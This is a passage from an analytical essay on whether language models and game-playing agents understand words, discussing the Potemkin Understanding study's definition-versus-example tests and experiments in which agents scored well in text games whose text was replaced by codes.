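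Okcu and colleagues' model sometimes reported that a wall blocked the way and then moved towards it. The model could see the whole grid, so researchers had few obstacles to correct action left to remove. But even a failure like this does not show that the model misunderstood "wall". Few people would say that the patient with frontal lobe damage who kept cutting misunderstood "cut", because we assume that he uses the word correctly in other situations. To support the claim that a model misunderstands a word, researchers would have to find that it uses the word inconsistently across situations.

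### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for inconsistencies of this kind. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, which it recognized when asked.

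The paper first explains why an exam can test a person's understanding with only a few questions. Treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives each piece of text *x* the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. There is one correct interpretation, *f*\*, and a set *F*ₕ of the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is the smallest set for which

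if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. This is possible because people tend to misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A language model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept, in a way that people do not.

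Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples. In two further tests, on nine models, the researchers measured how often a model contradicted its own earlier work. The researchers doubled some of the error rates so that 1 corresponds to guessing between two answers, and the last column of the table gives those rates without the doubling.

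| Test | Reported rate | Wrong or inconsistent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 27.5 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40 |
| Judge an example the model produced itself | 0.22 | 11 |
| Grade its own answers to related exam questions | 0.62 | 31 |

If a model can define a slant rhyme but cannot recognize one, that is better evidence of misunderstanding than a low game score. The task involves no map, parser or long history, so it seems a suitable test of whether the model understands the term.

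The evidence is open to several objections. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they do not report how often people failed at the same tasks. Some of the tasks also seem debatable. In the psychology tasks, the models had to recognize biases in internet forum posts, and people who understand the sunk cost fallacy might disagree about whether a post shows it. The framework also assumes that people do not answer questions about a concept correctly while misusing it in this way, although the three-year-olds in the card-sorting experiments came close to doing so.

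A definition may also be too easy a keystone, since a student can memorize one. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to classify several examples correctly before crediting them with the concept. Models that met this requirement were only modestly more reliable on further examples, so the problem does not come just from using definitions.

The claim that models have incoherent concepts is well supported for only some models. GPT-4o disagreed with its own judgement about 32 per cent of the examples it had produced, which is closer to guessing than to full agreement. For the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 2 per cent or less. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39 per cent of the tasks that required it to produce an example. Incoherent concepts probably do not explain most of these failures. The model may instead have had trouble meeting all the conditions at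 once.

The grading test has a similar problem. The researchers treat its result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, on the grounds that a model that wrongly rejects its own correct answer has also made a mistake about the concept. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then failed to accept that answer. Claude may have a confused concept of a cousin, or it may have miscounted the generations, as a person who knows what a cousin is can also do.

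In text environments, researchers could combine these tests with gameplay. They could ask a model to define "heat", to identify which of several game transcripts show an object being heated, and to heat an object when given a list of available commands. A model that could neither recognize nor perform the action would be more likely to misunderstand the word than one that failed only when it had to search the house for a stove.

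### High scores without words

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, published the year before ReAct, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether an agent needs to understand the text of a game to score well in it. They trained the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network on 12 Jericho games, running eight copies of each game in parallel for 100,000 steps per copy. As usual, the software gave the network a list of valid commands.

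In one version, they replaced every description and every command with a code. The living room in *Zork I* might become 0x6fc and the command "move rug" might become 0x3a04. The same text always had the same code, but texts that differed by a single word had unrelated codes, so the network could tell situations apart but not use any similarity between them. In another version, the commands stayed in English, but the network received only the name of its current location instead of the full description. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

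| Game | Full text | Location name only | Codes | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detective* | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 360 |
| *Pentari* | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 70 |
| *Zork I* | 39.4 | 29.0 | 35.5 | 350 |
| Average share of points, all 12 games | 21% | 12% | 25% | 100% |

The network scored lower with codes than with full text in only one game, *Zork I*. It did much worse when given only location names, although these were real words, because different situations in the same room then looked identical. The descriptions had helped by distinguishing situations, and codes did this just as well.

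This is possible because the network played the same game over many episodes, so it could learn that 0x3a04 is a good choice at 0x6fc without any information about rugs. The list of valid commands made this easier by leaving few choices to remember. The researchers also repeated the test with random events that differed between episodes. The average fell to about 17 per cent with both text and codes, so the network had not depended on every episode unfolding identically.

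In 2023, ChatGPT scored 10 points in *Zork I* when given a list of valid actions, although it could describe treasures and puzzles in English. The network that saw only codes scored 35.5. Judging understanding by score would therefore rank the network above ChatGPT, even though the network never saw a word of the game's text. An agent with this much practice in one game is about as likely to succeed without understanding the words as with it, so a high score is little evidence that it understands them.

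Meaning did seem to help when the game changed. Yao and colleagues took what a network had learned about the language of *Zork I* and retrained the rest of the network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. A version that had also practised working out which command led from one description to the next scored about 1 of the 7 available points, compared with about 0.3 for the network that used codes. The ordinary network did worse than the one with codes, so training on text does not automatically produce knowledge that transfers. The researchers recommend testing agents on unfamiliar games and making them write their own commands, so that they cannot rely on remembered choices.

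Prompted agents usually face a test of this kind, although they may have read walkthroughs of well-known games. An unpublished game like Derek James's ten-room dungeon removes most of that advantage. Claude Opus 5 finished it after working out what the crank did. A player who saw only codes would have needed trial and error, which would very probably have taken far longer. This single success is therefore stronger evidence that the model had grounded semantic competence in that game than the earlier models' failures were that they lacked it. Researchers could check by giving the same model a coded version of the dungeon and comparing the results, which would show how much it had relied on the meaning of the words.
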